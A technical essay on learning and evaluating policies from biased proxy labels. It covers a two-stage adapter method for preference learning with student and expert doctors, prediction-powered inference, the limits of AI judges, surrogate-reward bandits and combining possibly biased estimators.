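The shape V is a line segment when D is 1, a triangle when D is 2, and so on. Every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. The encoder τ turns a question into such weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, so the set of all possible weights is a simplex. The linear map Θ turns the weights into a point of V, and the decoder φ turns that point into an answer distribution. The true policy also uses the adapter a, which is a Lipschitz function that turns one set of weights into another.

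We can show that an adapter exists by constructing one. Applying Θ and then φ to a question's weights gives the proxy policy's answer distribution. By shared level sets, all questions with this distribution also have the same answer distribution under the true policy, so the first distribution determines the second. Image inclusion puts the second distribution within the decoder's range, so we can map it back through φ and Θ to a point of the simplex. The adapter is the function from the starting weights to this point. Each step increases distances by at most a constant factor, so the adapter does too.

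The theorem holds for any encoder, linear map and decoder that reproduce the proxy policy and meet the encoding condition, so training does not have to find one particular combination.

This suggests training in two stages. In the first, the developer fits τ, Θ and φ to the student comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which fits the reward that a policy implies, β·log(π/π_base), to the recorded choices. In the second, the developer freezes all three, inserts the adapter between the encoder and the linear map, and fits only the adapter to the expert comparisons. No patient needs labels from both kinds of doctor. Zhu and colleagues note that learning from both datasets at once might be more efficient, but separate stages let them count how many expert labels the adapter needs.

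### Why correlation plays no part

Laidlaw and colleagues' bounds require a positive correlation r between proxy and true reward. None of the conditions here includes r, and two versions of the three-answer example show how little r matters.

Let A be painkillers, B a blood test and C a rare answer that is worse than either. As before, the base policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and β is 0.1. For an ordinary headache, the true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. For a morning headache, they are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The two kinds of headache are equally common.

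Suppose the students recognise both kinds of headache but swap the treatments. Their reward for an ordinary headache is the true reward for a morning headache, and vice versa. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then −0.80. Optimising the students' reward directly gives most patients the wrong treatment and lowers the true reward from the base policy's 0.74 to 0.61.

Yet this proxy meets every condition. Both policies separate the same two groups and use the same two answer distributions, so D is 1. The distance between the groups is 0.3 under both policies, so L is also 1. The encoder can give ordinary headaches the weights (1, 0) and morning headaches (0, 1), and the adapter swaps the two. With enough expert labels, the second stage reaches the true policy, which earns 0.89.

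Now suppose the students merge two groups by treating morning headaches like ordinary ones. Half of the patients have ordinary headaches, 5% have morning headaches, and the other 45% have a different complaint, for which a blood test earns 0.9 and painkillers 0.6. The students treat ordinary headaches and this other complaint correctly, so they are right about 95% of patients. Here r is 0.91.

Image inclusion still holds, because the students order blood tests for some patients. But the true policy's outputs for ordinary and morning headaches are a distance of 0.3 apart, while the proxy policy's are a distance of 0 apart, so no value of L satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The encoder gives both kinds of headache the same weights, so the adapter has to return the same output for both. Even with unlimited expert comparisons, it converges to a compromise that prescribes painkillers about 92%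 of the time for each.

| | Swapped groups | Merged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r under the base policy | −0.80 | 0.91 |
| Share of patients the students misjudge | 100% | 5% |
| True reward for misjudged patients, base policy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| True reward for misjudged patients, proxy optimised directly | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| True reward for misjudged patients, after unlimited expert labels | 0.89 | 0.62 |

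A designer choosing between the two groups of students by their agreement with the expert would choose the second, which is also the better group if there will be no expert labels. The first group is better for the two-stage method, because a consistent mistake preserves the information about the patients and the expert labels can correct the mistake.

When the proxy merges cases, the harm depends on how differently the expert would treat them. An adapter could give every case in a merged group the expert's answer for one of them, so its error need not exceed the differences between the expert's answers within that group. Merging patients who need 9 mg with patients who need 11 mg may do little harm. Merging harmless headaches with dangerous ones leaves the dangerous ones untreated, and if those are rare, the average score can still be high. The developer could unfreeze the encoder and train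 it on expert labels as well, but it would then have to learn the missing distinction from those labels, and the theorem would no longer limit how many are needed.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared computer-generated preference labels with those of a human crowd on standing, walking and running tasks for simulated bodies. Policies could perform similarly without strong agreement between the two sets of labels, so label agreement was also an unreliable guide here. The synthetic labels replaced the human ones and no second stage corrected them, so the result doesn't test the adapter.

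Zhu and colleagues present these conditions as a guide to what expertise proxy raters should share with experts. The most important part of that expertise is noticing when two cases differ in a way the expert would act on. This suggests recruiting raters for that ability rather than for accuracy.

### A student who is less decided

In December 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported no experiments and described them as ongoing work. Their ICML poster adds an example they call real-world, though its questions are artificial. Each question is a point in five-dimensional space, drawn from a normal distribution. The true policy reduces this point to a single number, so D is 1, and turns that number into probabilities for three answers. The proxy policy tempers these probabilities, which means it divides their logarithms by T = 5 and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This turns odds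 of 32 to 1 between two answers into odds of 2 to 1.

If the base policy gives the three answers equal probability, tempering is the same as dividing the true reward by five. The proxy is then a rescaled copy of the true reward, so it is safe under Skalse and colleagues' definition, however hard one optimises it. The designer could recover the true policy by making β five times smaller, and would need expert labels only to estimate the factor of five.

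The example also does not quite fit the conditions. Zhu and colleagues state that it meets all of them, but image inclusion conflicts with the requirement that V be bounded. Suppose the expert gives odds of 2 to 1 for some question. By image inclusion, the student must give the same odds for some question, and the expert's odds for that question are 32 to 1. The student must also give odds of 32 to 1 somewhere, so the expert gives odds of 32⁵ to 1, about 34 million to 1, for another question. Repeating the argument produces ever larger odds, without limit. A bounded V allows only limited odds, because the decoder stretches distances by at most a constant factor. Both conditions can hold only if the expert always gives the three answers equal probability.

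With normally distributed questions, the odds may well be unlimited, and then V is the part that fails. The first stage would also have a practical problem if the log-odds are proportional to the single number. The students would then give the expert's answer to a question one standard deviation from the centre only when they meet a question five standard deviations out. A normal variable goes that far in a given direction about once in 3.5 million draws, so there would be almost no data on how to decode such answers.

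A student who is more confident than the expert avoids the conflict. Such a student already gives the expert's moderate odds on less clear-cut questions, and the adapter only has to make the student's answers less confident.

### Counting the labels

The expert labels in the second stage only have to determine the adapter. Zhu and colleagues bound how many labels are enough by counting the adapters that the labels must distinguish.

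If we divide the simplex into small cells, an adapter cannot change much within a cell, since it is Lipschitz, so choosing one output per cell describes it well enough. With N cells and M possible outputs for each, there are at most Mᴺ adapters to tell apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true average, the number of labels that suffices grows with log(Mᴺ)/ε² = N·log(M)/ε². Here ε is the largest gap allowed, for any candidate policy, between its average loss on the sample and its average loss over all possible expert comparisons. The loss on a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy's implied reward gives to the expert's choice, so guessing at random gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

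In D dimensions, N is about (96·K·√D/ε)ᴰ. The number of outputs M has the same exponent, but it appears only inside a logarithm. Up to a constant factor and a small term for the level of confidence, the sufficient number of expert labels is

n_with = (D/ε²)·(96·K·√D/ε)ᴰ·log(96·K₀·√D/ε).

K₀ limits how much the linear map and decoder together stretch distances, and K also includes the adapter.

Without proxy data, the designer must learn the whole function from questions to answer distributions. Zhu and colleagues assume that a general-purpose network represents each question by D′ numbers, where D′ is much larger than D. The corresponding formula is

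n_without = (D′/ε²)·(48·K·E·√D′/ε)^D′·log(48·K·E·√D′/ε),

where E is a further constant that depends on this representation and which they take to be much larger than 1. The next table sets ε to 0.1 and K, K₀ and E to 1, which favours the designer without proxy data.

| Dimension (D or D′) | With proxy data | Expert labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 2.7 billion | 600 million |
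| 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 5 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10³⁵ |

In the poster's example, the comparison is between 660,000 expert labels with D = 1 and five billion billion with D′ = 5. A modest reduction in dimension has such a large effect because the dimension is in the exponent.

Neither number is a realistic estimate. Even the smaller one, for a problem with three answers and one dimension, is more than thirty times the 19,600 human comparisons that Singhal and colleagues examined. The swapped-groups example shows how loose the formula is. Experts choose the better of the two treatments in only 57% of comparisons, so identifying the treatment they favour with 99% confidence takes about 250 comparisons for each kind of headache, or 500 in all. The right and wrong adapters differ in average loss by about 0.045, so ε would have to be below 0.022. At that ε, the formula still gives tens of millions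 of comparisons, even with the actual, smaller values of K and K₀.

The formula with proxy data in the table gives a larger number than the one without it when the dimensions are equal. Knowing the encoder and decoder cannot make learning harder, so the difference must come from the proof, which uses a cruder approximation for the adapter. The formulas therefore support a claim of improvement only when D′ is clearly larger than D.

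### Is the saving proved?

In the abstract of the published paper, Zhu and colleagues say that proxy data can "provably improve the sample complexity" of learning the true policy. They write the numbers of labels in their two theorems with the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, but the proofs show only that this many labels are enough. The theorems therefore compare one sufficient number with another, and a smaller sufficient number does not prove that fewer labels are needed. Nothing in the December 2024 version rules out a method that learns the true policy from far fewer expert labels and no proxy data.

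Another weakness of the comparison is that the theorem for expert labels alone and the theorem with proxy data use the same constant K, although K refers to distances between encoded weights in one case and distances in the general-purpose representation in the other. If the encoder stretches distances, the true policy may not satisfy the second theorem's smoothness assumption, in which case the two numbers describe different learning problems.

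In a simple case, it is easy to prove that proxy data reduces the expert labels needed. Suppose patients describe the two kinds of headache in 1,000 different wordings, and the words give no clue to which kind it is. Without proxy data, the designer can only guess the right treatment for a wording that no expert has labelled, so nearly every wording needs expert labels. At 250 comparisons per wording, that is about 250,000 comparisons. If the students' choices have already sorted the wordings into two groups, 500 expert comparisons are enough, even if the students swapped the treatments.

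In practice, the wording of prompts gives clues about which ones belong together, but this argument assumes it gives none. Zhu and colleagues use "I have a morning headache" and "I have a headache as I wake up" as examples of prompts that should receive the same answers. A language model that already represents these as similar does not need student doctors to group them. The more of these similarities the model captures before any labelling, the less the proxy data can add.

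Classical results in statistics suggest that the exponential growth with dimension is partly real. If a designer knows only that a function is smooth, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the dimension of its input. But designers often know more. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study rewards that depend on only k of d known features. They prove that the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to k·log(d/k)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and that a standard method nearly attains this rate. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k·log(d/k) is about 46, so the number of labels needed for a given error is roughly proportional to 46 rather than 1,000. These results assume no proxy data, so a fair test of the two-stage method would compare it with an expert-only method that also uses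 simple structure.

There is some practical evidence that a few labels can adapt a model once other data have fixed its main components. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share. The researchers report that about 10 responses from a new user are enough to infer that user's weights and adapt a chatbot to them. Other users' data correspond roughly to the students' prescriptions, and the new user's responses correspond to the expert labels. Unlike the students' prescriptions, however, one user's preferences are not a mistaken version of another's. The method also requires a version of image inclusion, because it cannot represent a user whose reward is not a weighted sum of the base functions.

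### What the first stage must deliver

The count of expert labels assumes that the first stage has recovered the encoder, linear map and decoder exactly. Zhu and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation when the proxy dataset is much larger than the expert dataset. But the proxy policy is also a function from questions to answer distributions, and without further assumptions it is as hard to learn as the true policy. Their formula for learning without a proxy implies that the first stage in the poster's setting could require 5 × 10¹⁸ student comparisons. That formula is far too pessimistic, as the headache example showed, but it is the only one they offer for this step. The method shifts most of the labelling from experts to students, which is worthwhile because student labels are cheap, but the designer still needs enough of them to learn the proxy policy.

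Too few student comparisons lead to errors that more expert labels can't fix. In the example with 1,000 wordings, suppose the students, too, choose their preferred treatment in only 57% of comparisons. With 250 student comparisons per wording, about 9 wordings end up in the wrong group. Because the encoder stays frozen in the second stage, those 9 receive the treatment meant for the other group, however many expert labels the designer collects. With 1,000 student comparisons per wording, the chance of misplacing any given wording drops to about one in a million.

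In this example, a designer can calculate how much student data is enough because there are only two groups and the noise level is known. For a chatbot, the encoder and decoder are large neural networks, and the developer must choose D before training. If D is too small, the first stage cannot reproduce the proxy policy. If D is larger than necessary, the adapter needs more expert labels. Zhu and colleagues do not bound how much errors in the learned encoder or decoder affect the final policy.

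## Can true labels correct a biased proxy?

The two-stage method works only if the proxy policy groups cases much as the expert does. Measuring how good an existing policy is requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose a designer has n answers labeled by both experts and an automatic judge, and the judge's scores for a much larger pool of N other answers. If n is large enough, the judge can be useful no matter how wrong its scores are.

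### Cancelling the bias

Write avg_n for an average over the n paired answers and avg_N for an average over the pool. The corrected estimate of the chatbot's average true reward is

avg_n(R) − λ·[avg_n(R̃) − avg_N(R̃)].

The bracket is a control variate, a quantity that averages zero over repeated samples but tends to rise and fall with the error in the estimate. If the experts happen to receive unusually good answers, their plain average is too high. The judge's average on those answers is probably also above its average over the pool, so subtracting a multiple of the difference removes part of the error.

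A judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high raises both averages in the bracket by 0.2, so the bias cancels. A bias that varies from answer to answer also cancels if the paired answers are a random sample from the same source as the pool. The two averages then have the same expected value, so the estimate is right on average for any λ chosen in advance.

The choice of λ affects only the variance. With a very large pool, the variance of the estimate is 1/n times

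Var(R − λR̃) = (1 − r²)·σ² + (λσ̃ − rσ)².

The last term disappears at λ = r·σ/σ̃, which leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the plain average's variance, σ²/n. Without the judge, the designer would need 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert labels to get the same precision. This factor is 1.33 at r = 0.5, 2.8 at r = 0.8 and about 10 at r = 0.95. In the three-answer example, where r is 0.88, the best λ is 1.95 and the factor is 4.4. Any λ between 0 and 3.9 gives a lower variance than the plain average there, so even a rough guess at λ helps.

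Correlation alone is enough here because nobody optimises the proxy, so the policy and r stay the same. The sign of r does not matter, since λ can be negative. The student doctors who swapped the two headache treatments had a correlation of −0.80 with the experts, so using their judgements makes each expert label worth 2.8 labels. At optimisation strength t = 60 in the three-answer example, r is −0.95 and further optimisation does harm, but the proxy's scores still make each expert label worth ten. At t = 29, where the correlation is close to zero, the scores add almost nothing.

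The relevant correlation is between the judge's scores and the labels the experts actually give. If experts in the three-answer example only say whether an answer is acceptable, their verdicts vary by chance even for identical answers, and the judge cannot predict this variation. The correlation under the base policy then falls from 0.88 to 0.31, and the gain falls from 4.4 times to 1.1 times.

A small pool of judge scores also reduces the gain, which is 1/(1 − r²·N/(N + n)) for N judge scores in the pool and n paired labels. With 300 expert labels and 100,000 judge scores, the gain is almost the same as with an infinite pool. When the pool is the same size as the set of paired labels, the gain at r = 0.95 drops from 10 times to 1.8 times.

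### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to predictions from machine-learning models. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without any assumption about the model that makes the predictions. Its examples include proteomics, astronomy and census analysis. The basic method for averages is the formula above with λ = 1, which survey statisticians have long known as the difference estimator.

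A valid interval can still be wider than the one from expert labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the predictions exceeds twice their covariance with the true labels. In the notation used here, λ = 1 narrows the interval only if σ̃ is less than 2·r·σ. The three-answer proxy satisfies this inequality, but if the judge gave the same scores out of 10 instead of out of 1, λ = 1 would multiply the variance by 13.

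*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore estimates the best λ from the data. This λ is the sample covariance of the two scores, divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the proxy's sample variance. If the judge's scale changes, λ changes to compensate. The paper proves that, in the limit of many labels, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

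Both versions assume that the paired answers and the pool come from the same distribution. Suppose the experts skip the long answers, so that in the three-answer example they score only A and B. The experts' average score is about 0.75 instead of 0.743. Because C has the highest proxy reward, the judge's average is slightly lower on the paired answers than on the pool, so the correction raises the estimate to 0.754. The correction increases the error because the experts skipped the answers on which the judge is most wrong.

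The designer must also fix the judge before using the paired labels. A judge trained on those labels would look more accurate on them than on the pool, and the two averages in the bracket would no longer have the same expected value. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers the case where no good judge exists and the designer has to train one from the few expert labels. Its method gives consistently more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training and using only the rest for the correction.

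### Tuning the correction with few labels

People most need the method when they have few labels, rather than in the limit of many. Angelopoulos and his co-authors wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, object that if there are too few expert labels to give a good average, there may also be too few to estimate how far to trust the judge. An error in λ adds to the variance through the term (λσ̃ − rσ)².

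They calculate the cost exactly. If the two scores are jointly normal and the pool is unlimited, the tuned estimate has a variance of

(σ²/n)·[n − (n − 2)·r²]/(n − 1).

This is below σ²/n exactly when |r| exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 expert labels and 0.10 with 102. When the true correlation is small, a sample correlation typically misses it by about 1/√n, so the judge helps only if its correlation is large enough to distinguish from sampling error in the paired labels. The next table converts the formula into the equivalent gain in expert labels.

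| Correlation r | Gain with the best λ | Gain, λ estimated from 100 labels | Gain, λ estimated from 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

The possible loss is small, at most 5% of the labels' value in this table. The shortfall from the ideal gain is larger at high correlations, where 20 labels give only half of it. Much of this shortfall arises because Mani and colleagues divide the covariance in the paired labels by the proxy's variance in the whole pool. If both are taken from the paired labels, their errors largely cancel when r is high, and the gain with 20 labels at r = 0.95 is 9.7 times. The threshold for any improvement stays the same.

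Using the same labels to choose λ and to form the estimate causes two further problems when the scores are not normal. The estimate becomes biased, though usually only slightly. In the three-answer example with 20 labels, the bias is about 0.0006, while the standard error of the plain average is 0.035. More seriously, the usual confidence intervals treat λ as known, so they are always narrower than the intervals from expert labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise.

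Cross-fitting removes the bias. The designer splits the paired labels in half, chooses λ on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Mani and colleagues derive the exact variance of this estimate for any joint distribution with finite fourth moments. It equals the plain average's variance, minus the gain from the correlation, plus a loss from error in estimating the covariance and another small term. If the mean squared error of the estimated covariance exceeds the squared covariance, the judge makes the estimate worse. Because each λ is chosen using only n/2 labels, the threshold for normal data rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels.

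Both versions were tested by resampling a protein dataset with proxy labels from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The correlation between the proxy and expert labels was 0.81. The version without splitting started to beat the plain average at about 10 expert labels, and the cross-fitted version at about 20. The normal formulas would have predicted 4 and 8. At 20 labels, the intervals without splitting contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted intervals or those from expert labels alone.

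Mani and colleagues conclude that a designer has to assume something about the judge's quality before deciding to use it. The assumption is often mild. With 300 expert labels, for example, cross-fitting helps on normally distributed data if the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels is above 0.08.

### A judge no better than the model it judges

Developers often want to evaluate a new model that is better than any model available to judge it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) first shows that an uncorrected judge can rank such models in exactly the wrong order. This happens when a yes-or-no classifier supplies the answer key for several better classifiers, each of which is right wherever the judge is right. Every additional question a better classifier gets right is then marked as a mistake because its answer contradicts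 the judge's, so the most accurate classifier scores lowest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key scrambled the ranking of the top ten models of July 2024, even though that judge was right on 79% of questions.

Correction with paired labels solves the ranking problem, since unbiased estimates rank models correctly once there are enough labels. Dorner and colleagues ask how many labels it saves. In their setting, each answer has a true score s of 0 or 1 and the judge gives a verdict of 0 or 1. Let b be the evaluated model's average true score, and let the agreement AG be the probability that verdict and true score match. They prove that if

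0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b,

then r² is at most 0.5, so the correction is worth at most a doubling of the expert labels.

Agreement counts the right answers that the judge approves and the wrong answers that it rejects. The model's score, b, counts all its right answers, approved or rejected. If agreement is no higher than b, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. Since agreement is at least 0.5, at least half of the approved answers must be right too. So given either verdict, the answer is right with some probability p of at least one half, and the remaining variance, p(1 − p), is at least (1 − p)/2. Averaged over both verdicts, the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. This is a fraction 1/(2b) of the original variance, b(1 − b), so the gain is at most 2b, which is less than two. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 1.8.

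A judge that approved every answer would be useless, but it would agree with the truth at a rate of exactly b. The theorem covers judges that agree with the truth no more often than that. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of its answers at random, the judge has no bias and agrees with the experts on 90.5% of answers, but its correlation with them is zero.

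Using another unbiased formula would not avoid the limit. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the formula with the best λ has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator that uses n random paired labels and N independent verdicts. This result assumes yes-or-no scores and an estimator that ignores the content of the questions. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, a similar condition on its recalibrated probabilities again limits the gain to two, but only for this formula.

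In the paper's experiments with 2024 models, the best possible gain on MMLU exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where human experts compare chatbot answers, the gain from using GPT-4 as a judge came close to two for some models but stayed below it. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU, the gain was slightly above two for the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. The theorem is about how a judge compares with the model it judges, so newer models change the result only if the judge improves relative to that model.

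The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the evaluated model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, the gain can reach 2/ε. For example, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 20. Such a judge may be possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there are enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately may also help somewhat, but in the experiments it rarely saved more than half the labels at the frontier.

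### Learning which option is best

Besides measuring a policy, the corrected estimate can guide decisions, as long as the designer can try each option and collect some true rewards for it. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which the designer chooses one of K options in each of T rounds and sees a noisy reward. The regret is the total true reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The classical method, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average reward so far and chooses the option with the highest total. Options tried less often have wider margins, which gives them another chance of being chosen.

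*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a proxy reward from a predictive model. Its method, MLA-UCB, replaces each option's plain average with the corrected average and narrows the margin accordingly. The method needs a pool of proxy rewards for each option before the start, and a proxy reward alongside every true reward afterwards.

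The proxy's averages may be off by any amount, rank the options in the wrong order, or even be the same for every option. For example, a video site could predict how long a user will watch from the user's past behaviour alone. This prediction is the same for every video, so it can't identify the best one, but the site can use it to tell whether a long viewing time came from a good video or from a user who watches everything to the end.

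For the regret analysis, Ji and colleagues assume that the true and proxy rewards of each option k are jointly normal, with unknown averages, variances and correlation r_k. Write Δ_k for the gap between the best option's average true reward and that of option k. If the pool for each inferior option grows at least as fast as (log T)^(4/3), the expected regret is at most

Σ_k 2Δ_k·log T / log(1 + Δ_k²/(σ_k²·(1 − r_k²))),

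summed over the inferior options, plus a term that grows more slowly than log T. With r_k = 0, the sum is the best possible result without a proxy. The designer does not need to know r_k or how biased the proxy is.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, sketches why lower variance reduces regret. The method keeps choosing an inferior option only while that option's margin is comparable to its gap Δ. After m tries the margin is roughly √(variance · log T / m), so the number of tries is proportional to variance · log T / Δ². Multiplying the variance by 1 − r² therefore multiplies the number of tries of the inferior option by the same factor.

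The exact formula gives nearly the same result when the gap is small compared with the noise, since log(1 + x) is then close to x. At r² = 0.5, the leading term falls by half for small gaps, but by only 37% if the gap equals one standard deviation of the reward. The proxy helps less with large gaps, but these are easy to detect without it.

Ji and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this leading term if the method's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem of this kind. The condition is needed because a method that always chooses the first option has no regret when that option is best.

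Real rewards are seldom normally distributed, so a second version of the method applies each choice to a batch of people, whose average reward is close to normal even if individual rewards are not. Its leading term also shrinks in proportion to 1 − r². The theorem requires individual rewards without heavy tails, gaps that are small relative to the noise in a batch average, and batches of at least 8·(log T)⁴ people, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is about 18,000 people per batch. The simulations support the method, but they typically used batches of 100, which are far too small for the theorem to apply.

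In simulations with normal rewards, five options and 1,000 rounds, regret fell roughly linearly as r² rose, even though the best option had the lowest average proxy reward. With at least 500 pooled proxy rewards per option, the method beat classical UCB whenever r² was above 0.1, and about 1,000 were enough for nearly the full benefit. In another test with non-normal rewards, linear regression predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.002), and regret was about the same as without a proxy.

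The two applications to real data had much weaker proxies. In one, the options were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash answering exam questions, and the proxy was whether the freely available Llama 3.1 70B got the same questions right. Llama's result indicates how hard a question is, but it is the same for all three options, and the average r² was 0.146. In the other, the options were 20 videos on a Chinese video app, and the proxy was predicted viewing time, with an average r² of 0.073. Ji and colleagues report that regret fell in proportion to r² in both cases, which implies reductions of about 15% and 7%.

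### Correcting a reward model

A chatbot has far too many possible answers to try each one, so developers rely on a reward model. The same correction applies to the training loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover logistic regression, and the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression if the reward is a weighted sum of features. For weights θ, the developer minimises

L_n(θ; expert) + λ·[L_N(θ; proxy) − L_n(θ; proxy)],

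where L_n is the average loss on the n comparisons with paired labels and L_N the average loss on the pool. For any fixed λ and θ, the expected value is the loss on expert choices, however biased the proxy raters are. With λ between 0 and 1 the function is convex, so the minimum is easy to find. As the number of labels grows, the method gives valid confidence intervals for the weights that best fit the experts' choices.

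Proxy data may not help even after their bias is removed. Suppose the reward model is flexible enough to give the experts' true choice probabilities. The difference between an expert's actual choice and the predicted probability is then due to chance, and a judge who sees only the question and the answers cannot predict it. This makes the covariance between expert and proxy terms zero in the large-sample variance formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues. The best λ is therefore also zero, and the proxy labels add nothing, whatever their overall correlation with the expert labels.

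A judge's labels can help when the judge takes into account something the reward model leaves out. If the reward model uses only an answer's length and number of citations, for example, a judge that reads the whole answer can explain some of the remaining variation. The correction then improves the estimated weights of a reward model that is too simple. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, student prescriptions reduce the number of expert labels needed because they are used to learn which cases belong together. The correction does not use the proxy data in this way.

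Large neural networks cause another difficulty, because the corrected loss subtracts the proxy loss on the paired comparisons. Where the expert and proxy disagree, the subtracted loss grows without limit as the network becomes more certain of the expert's choice. The comparisons in the pool prevent this if the network has to treat similar cases alike. But a network that can memorise the paired comparisons could push the corrected loss towards minus infinity without learning anything about other answers.

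Even an unbiased reward model does not guarantee a good policy. In the three-answer example, suppose experts compare 200 pairs of answers drawn from the base policy. Only about 8 of these comparisons are between C and either A or B. The standard error of the estimated reward gap between A and C is about 0.7, while the true gap is 0.5, so the reward model ranks C above A roughly one time in four. When it does, a developer who optimises it strongly gets a policy that always answers C. The proxy labels cannot reduce this risk by much, because the uncertainty comes from the experts' own choices. The developer still needs a cautious penalty like that of Huang and colleagues, or more expert labels on answers the base policy rarely gives.

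If experts label a random sample of the trained policy's own answers, the corrected average gives a guarantee about that policy, regardless of how the developer trained it. Suppose the developer optimises the three-answer proxy and compares the policies at t = 10, 29, 60 and 121. The policy at t = 121 scores highest on the proxy but is no better than the base policy. With enough expert labels, the corrected averages show that the policy at t = 29 is the best of the four. If the experts' scores equal the true rewards, using the proxy roughly halves the number of labels needed at t = 10 but does not reduce it at t = 29.

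## What if the size of the proxy's bias is unknown?

Designers often have proxy data without paired labels. A developer may have logs from an earlier product, or ratings from people in another country, but no way to get the same people to score the answers that experts have labelled. The proxy data then give a precise average of a somewhat different quantity from the one the developer wants to measure.

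Suppose 100 expert labels each have a variance of 1, so their average has a standard error of 0.1 and an expected squared error of 0.01. Suppose also that the proxy dataset is so large that its average has a bias b but no sampling error. The proxy average then has a squared error of b², so used alone it beats the expert average only if the bias is smaller than 0.1 in size. A significance test can miss biases larger than this. If we use the proxy average unless a 5% test finds a difference between the two averages, the bias must be about 0.28 in size for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

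| Bias | Chance that the test reports a bias | Squared error, experts alone | Squared error, proxy alone | Squared error, proxy unless the test reports a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

The precaution helps when the bias is small and makes little difference when it is large. At intermediate levels, it increases the experts' squared error, at worst by a factor of about 2.5. A different test would shift this harmful range but not remove it. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) explains that when an unbiased estimate of a single number is combined with a possibly biased one, any combination that does better than the unbiased estimate at some levels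 of bias must do worse at others. The bias threshold is the paper's term for the level above which a combination does worse, and it is about 0.084 for the rule in the table.

When there are three or more averages to estimate at once, rather than a single number, an estimator that James and Stein published in 1961 lowers the total squared error of the estimates at every level of bias, assuming normal errors of known variance. It shrinks the expert averages towards the proxy's, and the differences between the two sets of averages indicate how large the biases typically are. The estimate of any one average can still get worse.

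### What a bias bound is worth

A designer who knows a bias bound V, a limit on how far the proxy's average can lie from the true average, can do better. Give the average of n expert labels a weight of α and the proxy's average a weight of 1 − α. The expected squared error is then

α²/n + (1 − α)²·b² ≤ α²/n + (1 − α)²·V².

The right-hand side is smallest at α = V²/(V² + 1/n), where it equals 1/(n + 1/V²). The bound V is therefore worth at least 1/V² extra expert labels, which is 400 for V = 0.05, 100 for V = 0.1 and only 4 for V = 0.5. The combination can still do better than the experts alone if the bias is somewhat larger than V. With 100 expert labels and V = 0.1, it does worse only if the bias exceeds 0.17.

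Without a bound on the proxy's bias, it is easier to limit how much the bias harms an estimate than to state how accurate the estimate is. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) presents an estimator that combines a randomised trial with observational data, adapts to an unknown bias, and comes close to the best possible worst-case rate. It also shows that confidence intervals cannot in general adapt unless the size of the bias is known. A valid interval has to cover the true average whatever the bias is, and if the bias has no limit, the proxy's average is compatible with every true average.

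### Two markets with the same records

The problem is worse when the designer hopes to use proxy data to avoid collecting true rewards. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) studies this for bandit problems in which the designer has old records of rewards for each option. Its example is a company that launches a product in Singapore and has past sales data from the United States.

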